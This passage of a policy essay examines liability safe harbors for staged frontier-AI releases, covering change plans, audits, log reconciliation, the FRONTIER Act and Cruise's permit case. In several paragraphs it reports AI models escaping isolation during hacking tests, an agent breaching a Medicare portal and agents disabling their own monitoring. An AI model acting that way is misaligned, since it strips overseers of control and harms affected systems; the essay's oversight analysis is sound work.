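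These plans have also never covered anything like a frontier model. FDA had authorized 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, and none used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Useful changes to an alarm are much easier to list than useful changes to a model that writes, codes and hacks.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, unless the provider defined the change in its original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act leaves open how detailed that definition must be. In the United States, Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave regulators to decide what counts as a substantial modification, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

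### Three changes to the example release

Suppose the developer in the example release filed a change plan along with its deployment plan. The change plan lets it retrain the misuse filter, as long as outside testers get past the new version in no more than 5 of 1,000 scripted attempts. During Stage B, when 50,000 people have access, the developer wants to make three changes.

The retrained filter is the simplest case. If it passes the test, the developer can install it and keep its protection. If it fails, the developer keeps the old filter and is still protected. But the developer must not train the filter on the testers' scripts, because the filter could then pass by recognizing them and still miss a new trick.

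The number of times a developer can repeat the test also matters, because a filter that should fail can pass by chance. Suppose a new filter lets through 1% of attempts, twice the limit. On average, ten of 1,000 test attempts would succeed, but about 7% of the time five or fewer would, and the filter would pass. A developer that tested ten equally flawed versions would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one past the test. The plan should therefore require the developer to report every failed test, and the regulator should demand a larger test after the first few failures.

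The developer needs a new approval before adding a tool that lets the model run code, because the change plan does not list that tool. The regulator approved the release after seeing how well the model hacks without it. With the tool, the model can try an attack, read the error message and try again, so it may hack far better than the original tests showed. If the developer adds the tool without a new approval, it should lose its liability protection for any attack in which the model ran code.

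The developer could point out that users can already do this by running the model's code on their own computers and pasting back the errors. That is why it should have tested the model with such a tool before it filed. The regulator could then have approved the tool as a planned change, and the developer would not have to wait now. Even without those tests, the second review need not repeat the first. FDA focuses on whatever has changed most, and the AI regulator could review only the hacking tests and the filter.

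On day 50, a tester finds a phrase that reliably gets past the filter. Within an hour, the developer makes an emergency fix that blocks every request mentioning another person's computer. In doing so, it has skipped the test its plan requires for a new filter and locked out security firms doing legitimate work.

Protection should continue when a developer makes an urgent safety fix before getting approval, for the same reason that a trial sponsor can act first when patients are in immediate danger. The developer would have to show that the danger was apparent, that the fix was aimed at that danger, and that the developer told the regulator within the 72 hours the plan allows for incidents. The exception should also expire, and 45 days seems a reasonable limit because the government's provisional emergency orders would lapse after that long under the FRONTIER Act. By then the developer should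 have tested the new rule or removed it.

Suppose the hurried rule crashes the filter, and a criminal gets in during the two hours that traffic goes unscreened. The exception excuses the developer for skipping the test, but it should not excuse the outage, because the plan separately requires the filter to run on all traffic. If the outage were excused too, developers would have little reason to monitor their emergency fixes.

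The regulator can make such emergencies rarer by approving some rollbacks and restrictions in advance. FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling a device back to an earlier version. The example plan could likewise let the developer restore an older filter, suspend accounts or return to the 200 organizations of Stage A at any time. These steps would then not deviate from the plan, so the developer would have no legal reason to hesitate.

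### When the approved plan falls behind

A strict rule against changes can also make a release more dangerous. Suppose that after Stage C begins, the developer considers adding the $3 million-a-year safeguard it left out, which would halve the expected harm of $20 million a year. If it keeps to the plan and has immunity, it bears none of that harm. If adding the safeguard counts as a deviation and ends the immunity, the developer pays for the safeguard and could also be liable for the remaining $10 million a year, which would leave it up to $13 million a year worse off for making the model safer.

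Requiring approval first solves only part of this problem, because the public bears the extra risk during the wait. At $10 million a year in avoidable expected harm, a 30-day review of the safeguard would cost the public about $800,000. A 302-day review, the average for a PMA, would cost about $8 million.

Developers should be able to add safeguards by notifying the regulator, which could reverse the change later. As FDA's special supplement suggests, they should not be able to replace an approved safeguard this way. Replacing a filter, for example, could make the release less safe even if the developer honestly expects it to be safer.

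Permission to make improvements does not require a developer to make them. A manufacturer that never makes the changes in its FDA plan has not deviated from it, and a developer could likewise leave a better filter unused. A safe harbor therefore also needs a duty to update. Protecting the developer for omitting the $3 million safeguard is at least defensible, because the regulator knew about the omission when it approved the release. But the regulator could not have judged how the developer would respond to a danger discovered after approval.

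The example plan's four halting findings stop the next stage, but there is no next stage after day 91, so a hacking ability discovered later would have no automatic consequence. In clinical trials, HHS has advised that when new information about risks changes what patients need to be told, researchers cannot enroll new subjects until the ethics board has approved revised consent documents. The developer could similarly have to stop opening new accounts until the regulator approves a revised plan. For a severe danger, it would also have to restrict existing accounts.

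The deadline for acting should depend on the danger. The RISE Act's 30 days might be fine for correcting a description of how a model reads scans. But if a new trick raised the yearly risk of the $10 billion harm from 0.2% to 2%, the expected harm would be about $16 million over 30 days, compared with about $1.6 million over 72 hours.

Like the reporting duty in Ohio's bill, a duty to update does not address dangers that a developer has avoided finding. Expiry dates help because the developer must retest the model to keep its protection, even if it knows of no new problems. Six months might be a sensible term for a hacking model, since attackers keep finding new ways around filters. The renewal tests should include any that have appeared since the last approval.

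Expiry dates have drawbacks, too. If each of 20 major models a year needed two renewals, and each renewal took a quarter of the original review effort, the regulator would need about ten more full-time reviewers, and more as older models accumulated. A developer that applied for renewal on time should keep its protection while it waits for a decision, but should not be able to expand access. Expiry also works only while the developer controls the model. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies or improve their safeguards, so the regulator would have nothing to enforce at renewal.

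## Detecting and verifying departures from the plan

A developer may depart from its plan without telling anyone, and sometimes without knowing it. The regulator needs to find out during the release, while it can still halt the next stage, and the hospital needs to find out afterward, when it sues. Both would depend heavily on the developer's own records.

A safe harbor can put the burden of proof on the developer, so that missing records count against the developer, but this helps only if someone can tell that records are missing.

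### What somebody would have to check

| What the regulator needs to know | Most useful evidence | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | Cryptographic attestation, repeat tests | Machines that don't report, special treatment for known testers |
| Which tests the developer ran | Raw results, computing records, interviews | Failed runs that nobody recorded |
| Whether the safeguards were on | Filter logs, disguised test attacks | Traffic that never reached the log |
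| Who had access | Account records matched to payments | Stolen or shared passwords |
| What the developer did with the model internally | Interviews, whistleblowers, outsiders with staff-level access | Narrow access, fear of dismissal |

The regulator can identify the approved model by keeping its hash, a short string computed from the model file that changes if even one weight changes. With remote attestation, secure hardware computes a hash of what a machine has loaded and signs it with a key that the machine's operator can't reach. A valid signature on the approved hash is strong evidence that this machine loaded the approved weights. It is not evidence about machines that don't report, and it covers the filter only if the hardware also hashes the filter's software.

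Repeat tests need less cooperation, because an outsider can send the model the same questions as before and check whether the answers still follow the same pattern. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to 31 services that sell access to Meta's Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of them differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. The method can show that something changed, but not whether the change made the model more dangerous.

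A company that can tell when a regulator is testing it can behave differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. The Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. An AI regulator should therefore run many of its tests through ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to the regulator.

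The developer's own test results also need checking. A rule requiring it to report every failed test is easier to enforce if it must register each test before running it. An auditor could then compare the register with records of computing use and ask the staff who ran the tests why they repeated any. Interviews can reveal informal tests and the reasons for decisions, which logs rarely contain. But employees forget things, and some will protect their employer, so interviews are usually more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing what happened.

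A log of the misuse filter cannot show whether the filter was effective, because a badly weakened filter still leaves a record each time it runs. Disguised test attacks test whether it works. Account records cannot distinguish a security firm from a criminal using its stolen password.

Internal use is the hardest to check, and a plan that begins at release may not cover it. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), OpenAI's models got past isolation controls in July 2026 during the company's own hacking tests. They compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No customer was involved. A deployment plan for a hacking model should cover tests before Stage A, and the regulator should get the test records.

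Whistleblowers can report things that no log would contain, such as a manager's instruction to ignore a threshold, but they may be mistaken or know only part of the story. A regulator should treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to investigate, and should not assume that a developer is following its plan because nobody has reported a problem. The same applies to incident reports, which show that something went wrong and that somebody noticed.

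### How drug trials find deviations

FDA's rules make the sponsor responsible for monitoring its own trial. The sponsor sends monitors to participating hospitals to compare the reported data with patients' medical charts. For years many sponsors checked nearly every entry. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz et al., 2014) examined more than 1,100 trials and found that these checks changed only about 1% of the data. Since 2013, FDA has encouraged sponsors to concentrate instead on whatever matters most to patients' safety and the trial's result.

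Tying liability protection to an approved plan requires a way to tell serious departures from trivial ones. FDA's December 2024 draft guidance, *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices*, calls a deviation "important" if it might significantly affect a patient's rights, safety or well-being, or the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data. Giving the wrong dose would usually qualify. Taking a blood pressure reading a day late usually would not. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, revised in 2025, the sponsor sets the criteria for its own trial.

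The example plan could do the same, with the regulator approving the criteria. An 11-day filter outage would be a material deviation. An incident report that arrived an hour after the 72-hour deadline would also be a deviation, but a developer should not lose its protection over it.

Deviations are common even in well-run clinical trials. In 2022, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which collects data from drug companies, published benchmarks showing an average of about 119 deviations per Phase 3 trial, affecting roughly a third of the patients. The companies counted these themselves and did not all use the same definitions, so a low count can result from either a careful trial or poor monitoring. If a developer ran a hacking model for thousands of users for 90 days and reported no deviations, its monitoring would probably be inadequate.

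FDA also inspects trials itself. Its inspectors visit the hospitals and can copy their records, but they can't visit many. The HHS inspector general's 2007 report, *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials*, estimated that the agency had inspected about 1% of trial sites from 2000 to 2005. Inspections often come after the last patient has finished, which is too late to protect the patients, though they can still protect the data.

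Published accounts may omit what inspectors find. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, including protocol violations in 42 trials and false information in 22. Only 3 of the 78 journal articles about those trials mentioned what the inspectors had found, which shows why an injured hospital should not have to rely on the developer's published account. The study covered only trials with known problems, so it can't show how common such problems are.

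People checking a clinical trial have a large advantage over those checking an AI developer because they can compare the sponsor's data with patient charts, which hospitals own and keep for treatment. An AI developer usually makes all the records of its own release, so an auditor who finds that its logs agree may still not know whether they are accurate.

### How many records an audit needs

Suppose the model in the example release handles 10 million requests a day. During Stage B a software update switches off the filter for 2% of the traffic, and nobody notices for 11 days. The plan halts the next stage if traffic goes unscreened for more than an hour, so this is a clear breach. But the affected share of the 90-day record is small:

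0.02 × 11/90 ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%

If an auditor picks *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one unscreened request is 1 − (1 − 0.0024)^*n*. With 100 records the chance is about 22%, so the developer would probably get a clean report. With 500 it is about 71%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,225 records.

The arithmetic assumes equal traffic every day, which a staged release won't have. If Stage A had a fiftieth of Stage B's daily traffic and the outage happened in Stage A, the auditor would need about 41,000 records from the whole period to have a 95% chance of finding it. A separate sample from Stage A would need only about 410. An auditor should therefore sample each stage separately, and probably each way of reaching the model too.

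Finding one unscreened request proves that a deviation occurred but gives little information about its size. A sample of 1,225 requests would contain about three unscreened ones on average, and finding three is consistent with an unscreened share of anywhere from roughly 0.05% to 0.7% of the traffic. The auditor would then have to find when the outage began and ended.

If each of the 900 million records shows whether the filter ran, a computer could check them all. Sampling matters more for questions that need a person's judgment, such as whether the filter should have let a particular request through.

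Neither method works if the log omits the affected traffic. Suppose the 2% came through a cloud reseller whose connection skipped both the filter and the log. On each of the 11 days, the log would hold 9.8 million requests, all of them screened, and an auditor who read every one would find nothing wrong.

Comparing the log with records kept for other purposes can reveal missing requests. If the developer billed customers for 10 million requests on a day when it logged 9.8 million, 200,000 are missing from the log. If those requests came through a reseller, the reseller's records would also show them. The plan should list every route to the model and require the developer to reconcile these totals daily. The developer could also send the regulator a daily hash of the log, which would let the regulator detect later edits but not requests that were never logged.

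A regulator that relies only on what a company discloses can miss the most important evidence, as California's did when the robotaxi company Cruise withheld footage of a crash.

### What the FRONTIER Act would check

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains the most detailed American scheme for checking frontier developers. It would check whether a company follows its published safety framework. The bill has no deployment plans and offers developers no protection from lawsuits in return, but its methods would still suit a safe harbor.

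The duties grow with a company's size. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Its report would state whether the company had "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The company would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

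The bill doesn't define a material deviation, so each auditor would decide what counts as one. An auditor would also have no reason to mention the 11-day outage unless the company's framework had promised to run the filter, so a company with a vague framework could deviate from it in fewer ways.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed independent verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. That standard would cover the missing $3 million safeguard, which a compliance audit would overlook. The verifier would itself be immune from most lawsuits over models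 it had assessed.

The developer would have 14 days to answer a report, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the answer was adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

Between assessments, the government would depend on incident reports. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The term covers four events:

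- someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A filter outage is not on the list. In the example release, the government might not learn of one until the verifier's next report, up to six months later, or until a criminal had used the gap to attack the hospital. A deployment plan could fix this by requiring the developer to report every safeguard failure above a set size.

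Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation. If the framework required the filter, the 11-day outage could bring a fine of up to $11 million. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day.

The hospital would benefit less from this than the government would. The bill exempts the verifiers' reports from public records requests, and companies could redact the published versions to protect trade secrets or security. But developers and verifiers would have to keep unredacted copies for at least five years, so the evidence would probably still exist when the hospital's lawyers demanded it in court.

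The bill also does little for employees who want to report a deviation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, notes that the bill omits the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' June draft, even though it creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report an incident. Employees could lose their jobs for using the channel. California's 2025 frontier law does protect safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors.

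LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking entry, lists no House action on the bill since its referral to two committees on July 23. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach.

Trahan then released a revised version in November. The July bill would have barred states from imposing their own requirements on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The revised version does not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would let the government block dangerous models and still relies on independent verifiers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the July bill's lead sponsor,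 is not formally sponsoring the revised version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

Two rival bills handle checking differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, which makes it the closest of the three to a deployment plan, and would also use independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. This arrangement would be the best of them at catching deviations that never reach a customer. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time.

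### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have started giving outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees'. It compared them to resident examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

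Using inside access, METR concluded in a November review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. An outsider with only the public report could have complained that it was vague, but would have had little basis for saying which way it was wrong. However, the finding came about three months after the report, which is as long as the whole staged part of the example release. An evaluator checking a deployment plan would need to see the filter's records daily and be free to call the regulator the same day.

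In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each also works within an agreed scope, and this limit matters most for verification. An assessor who has agreed to study whether models deceive their users would have no reason to see the filter's logs, so the lack of any reported problem with the filter would not be evidence that it was working.

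More outside checks may be coming. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has a nonbinding accord with the leading companies. In early December the two sides agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Even if these auditors are good, a court could not safely treat their reports as proof that a developer had followed a plan, because the companies would be hiring them within four weeks under a voluntary agreement.

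Voluntary reporting can take far longer than a 72-hour rule would allow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The FRONTIER Act might not have helped much, because its reporting rule does not require a developer to tell the victim. Incident reports go to the U.S. Commerce Department, and also to the police when lives are in danger. A safe harbor should require developers to notify victims, who can then secure their systems and who later have to prove what happened.

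People are also an important source of evidence, but they can be afraid to talk. On October 9, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust, saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

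Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Either way, evaluators who rely on interviews need employees who are willing to disagree, and the three said in a letter that they feared the episode had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. The plan could reduce the doubt by naming the outside evaluators and stating what employees may tell them without asking permission. California's whistleblower protection would not clearly cover such conversations, because the law lists officials and people inside the company, not private evaluators.

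AI agents can weaken their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), so a developer should keep some of its logs where its agents can't change them.

### Relief for companies that report

Regulators will miss many deviations, so they would like companies to report their own. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the policy group ARI, describes liability as a stick and immunity as a carrot that in principle encourages companies to be open about what they do.

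In October 2026, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. At a White House meeting on November 12, however, task force officials recommended that federal agencies ease their liability policies to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

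A Reuters account of the same meeting, carried in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), described the aim somewhat differently, as getting operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Legal relief is easy to justify for a hospital that reports an attack on itself, but harder to justify for the developer whose model carried out the attack.

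According to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, a memo dated December 7 asks agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to report incidents they have no legal duty to disclose, and to propose ways of easing the liability that can follow. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

The example release shows why relief might work. Suppose the developer discovers its 11-day outage on the last day and faces a fine of $11 million. If it keeps quiet and an auditor later checks 100 records, the auditor has a 22% chance of finding the outage, so the expected fine is about $2.4 million. Reporting the outage and paying the full fine costs over four times as much. A regulator could change this incentive in several ways.

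| Rule | Expected fine if the developer hides the outage | Fine if it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100-record audit, no relief | $2.4 million | $11 million |
| 100-record audit, 90% off for reporting | $2.4 million | $1.1 million |
| 100-record audit, $60 million fine for hiding | $13.2 million | $11 million |
| 1,225-record audit, no relief | $10.5 million | $11 million |

Relief matters most where audits are weak. With the larger audit, a modest discount would be enough. The table leaves out other ways a departure could come to light, such as through a whistleblower or a customer, which make hiding it less attractive. It also leaves out the hospital, which could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit. A developer that would lose its whole safe harbor by reporting an outage has far more than $11 million at stake.

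Aviation has a well-tested version of the discount. Since the 1970s, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who reports within 10 days can generally avoid a Federal Aviation Administration penalty for the same event, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal or led to an accident. NASA can collect the reports because it doesn't enforce the rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It compares systems run by regulators with those run by non-regulatory agencies, and considers how voluntary reporting fits alongside mandatory reporting.

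The White House approach fits near misses, where a company has no duty to report and the information could help others. Companies currently have few places to send such reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in September that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. Legal protection is also limited. Agencies can agree not to impose their own penalties, but a memo can't stop the hospital from suing under state law. The 2015 federal law that protects companies from liability for sharing certain information about cyber threats was due to expire on December 11. *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

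The case for reducing a developer's fine is much weaker when its approved plan already required it to report the incident. The developer accepted that duty in return for protection from lawsuits, so a reduced fine would reward it twice. It should get one only if it reports the problem on time, before anyone else finds it, and fixes it. If the developer hides an outage and an attack on a hospital succeeds because of it, the developer should not be able to use the plan as a defense when the hospital sues.

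## Consequences of a deviation, and the record of self-driving car permits

A developer that hides a departure from its plan has a weak claim to keep its protection, but most departures will be more ordinary. In the example release, the developer might repair the filter after its 11-day outage and tell the regulator on time. Three months later, a criminal might get past the repaired filter and attack the hospital. Whether the developer still has its safe harbor depends on five choices in the statute.

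### Five choices about forfeiture

| Choice | Answer that helps the developer | Answer that helps the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Must the deviation be material? | Yes | No, any departure counts |
| Must it have caused the harm? | Yes, and the hospital has to prove it | No |
| Can the developer cure it? | Yes, protection returns after the repair | No |
| Who decides? | The regulator | A court |
| When does protection end? | Only while the deviation lasts | From the first day of the release |

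English insurance law once gave the harshest answer to most of these questions. In *De Hahn v. Hartley* (1786), a shipowner had promised an insurer that the ship would leave Liverpool with at least 50 crew. It left with 46 and took on six more in Anglesey a few hours later. When the ship was lost later in the voyage, the insurer owed nothing. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, breaking such a promise now suspends the cover until the policyholder puts the breach right. The insurer must also pay if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred.

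A materiality requirement is easy to defend, because without one the hospital's lawyers would search the records for any slip at all.

Causation is a harder question. If the statute doesn't require the deviation to have caused the loss, the hospital can recover damages for a fault that may have had nothing to do with that loss. If the hospital has to prove causation, it may fail only because the developer holds the logs. Ohio's bill puts that burden on the injured party, and patients who sue over a departure from a device's approval bear a similar one. The 2015 insurance rule looks fairer because the party that broke the promise has to show that the breach made no difference. The developer could do this by showing that the criminal opened an account after the repair.

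Restoring protection after a repair gives developers a reason to fix faults quickly, but a repair can't undo harm that has already begun. If the criminal used unscreened traffic in Stage B to write the attack software and waited three months to use it, the developer should be liable for the attack even though the filter was working by then.

The regulator knows the plan best and can act within days. But it also approved the plan and failed to notice the outage, so it has an incentive to call the deviation minor. It may also never decide, as Michigan patients found when their claims depended on an FDA finding of fraud. A better division would let the regulator control the release, by halting a stage or revoking approval, and let a court decide the hospital's claim. The court could use the regulator's findings as evidence without waiting for them.

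A developer that deviates from its approved plan should lose protection from the day the deviation began. If protection ended only when somebody discovered the deviation, developers would benefit from being slow to look for it. Removing protection from the first day of the release makes sense if the developer lied in its filing, because the regulator never approved the release that took place. But if the deviation began on day 50, this would punish the developer for the 49 days on which it followed the plan.

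### What a deviation should cost

The rules also have to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the developer could save $5 million by running an untested filter for 11 days. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the fine would be $11 million. If the regulator has a 20% chance of noticing, the expected fine is $2.2 million, so a developer that cared only about money would go ahead.

Losing the safe harbor raises the price. The release has an expected harm of $20 million a year. Suppose that an unprotected developer would end up paying full damages 80% of the time, since victims can't always prove their case. Suppose also that investigators would find the deviation 90% of the time after a catastrophe, when they would look much harder than a routine auditor does. A year without protection then costs the developer

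$20 million × 0.8 × 0.9 = $14.4 million

Losing protection for only the 11 days costs 11/365 of that, or about $0.43 million.

| Consequence | Expected cost to the developer | Result of saving $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $2.2 million | $2.8 million ahead |
| Fine, and no protection for the 11 days | $2.6 million | $2.4 million ahead |
| Fine, and no protection for a year | $16.6 million | $11.6 million behind |

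Only the loss of a year's protection deters this deviation, but it would be a bad penalty for every deviation. Filing an incident report an hour late saves the developer nothing and adds almost nothing to the risk. If the developer also lost a year's protection for it, the expected cost would be $14.4 million, the same as for running an untested filter. The developer would then have reason to spend millions on paperwork instead of on the filter, and to hide small lapses that it would otherwise report. If deviations are as common in AI releases as in drug trials, nearly every developer would lose its protection, and few would submit a plan.

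An advantage of the shorter loss of protection is that its cost rises with the danger of the deviation, and a harmless lapse would still cost very little. The $0.43 million estimate applies if the cheaper filter is as good as the approved one. If the cheaper filter made a catastrophe ten times as likely during those 11 days, the lost protection would cost about $4.3 million, and the total of $6.5 million would exceed the saving.

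The shorter forfeiture would be enough to make this deviation unprofitable if a regulator also imposed a fine of about $2.1 million a day or raised the chance of detection from 20% to about 42%. The 1,225-record audit described earlier would have a much higher chance of detection than 42% if the filter's records showed which version had run.

These figures assume that the developer could pay the full judgment. A company worth $2 billion can pay at most a fifth of a $10 billion judgment, so its expected loss from a year without protection is about $2.9 million. The fine brings the total to $5.1 million, barely more than the saving. Fines and compulsory insurance therefore matter more for smaller developers, because the threat of a ruinous lawsuit affects them less.

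### California's permits for self-driving cars

California has years of experience with staged permission for a risky technology. Under rules the California DMV announced on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver in the car, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. It must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, which California had previously barred. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

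A company that wants to run robotaxis must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules don't change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). People who drive the cars remotely need a permit too. The DMV dropped a plan to require one for remote assistants, who need only a valid driver's license, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

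The testing mileage is limited evidence that a car is safe. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one per 17,000 miles, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to drug trials. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so a clean test can't rule out a car that crashes about 30 times as often as a human driver. Like Stages A and B of the example release, the mileage mostly reveals frequent problems. For rarer ones, the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after deployment.

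The DMV therefore collects data once the cars are on the road. Manufacturers report collisions, system failures, hard braking, cars that stop and can't move, and miles traveled. Police can send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

The 2026 rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather, so it has options short of suspending a permit. An AI regulator would need the same range of responses, because a regulator that can only revoke approval or do nothing will often do nothing. In the example release, the regulator could respond to a filter failure by returning the developer to the 200 organizations of Stage A, which would reduce the danger without ending a useful service.

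None of these permits protects a company from lawsuits. California law requires the manufacturer to show that it can pay at least $5 million for injuries, through insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance. Under the SAFETY Act, by contrast, the required insurance also caps what a seller can owe. Someone injured by a driverless car in California can sue the company for negligence or a defective product, and the permit is at most evidence in the company's favor.

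### What Cruise told its regulators

The case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows what can happen when a permit holder is not candid about an accident. The Public Utilities Commission had recently allowed the company to carry paying passengers in its driverless cars, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024). The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

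Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that on a video call with NHTSA the next morning, Cruise employees described the accident without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a report that was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash but left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it neither corrected the report nor mentioned the dragging in a later one due 10 days after the crash.

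The California DMV gave a similar account of its own meeting with Cruise. The department wrote in its suspension order that the video Cruise played ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to rely on the video rather than describe what happened, and that poor internet connections had interrupted playback in some meetings. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

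On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It halted driverless operations nationwide within days, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to *NHTSA* (Chapman, 2024), a news story about the agency's later penalty.

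| Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The DMV suspends its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | The Public Utilities Commission fines it $112,500 |
| September 2024 | It agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and file a corrective action plan |
| November 2024 | It agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding its robotaxi business |

The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, less than Cruise lost on an average day in 2023. The woman could seek compensation because the permits gave Cruise no immunity, and press reports put her settlement at between $8 million and $12 million. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than the fines, because it could no longer run the service it had just won permission to sell.

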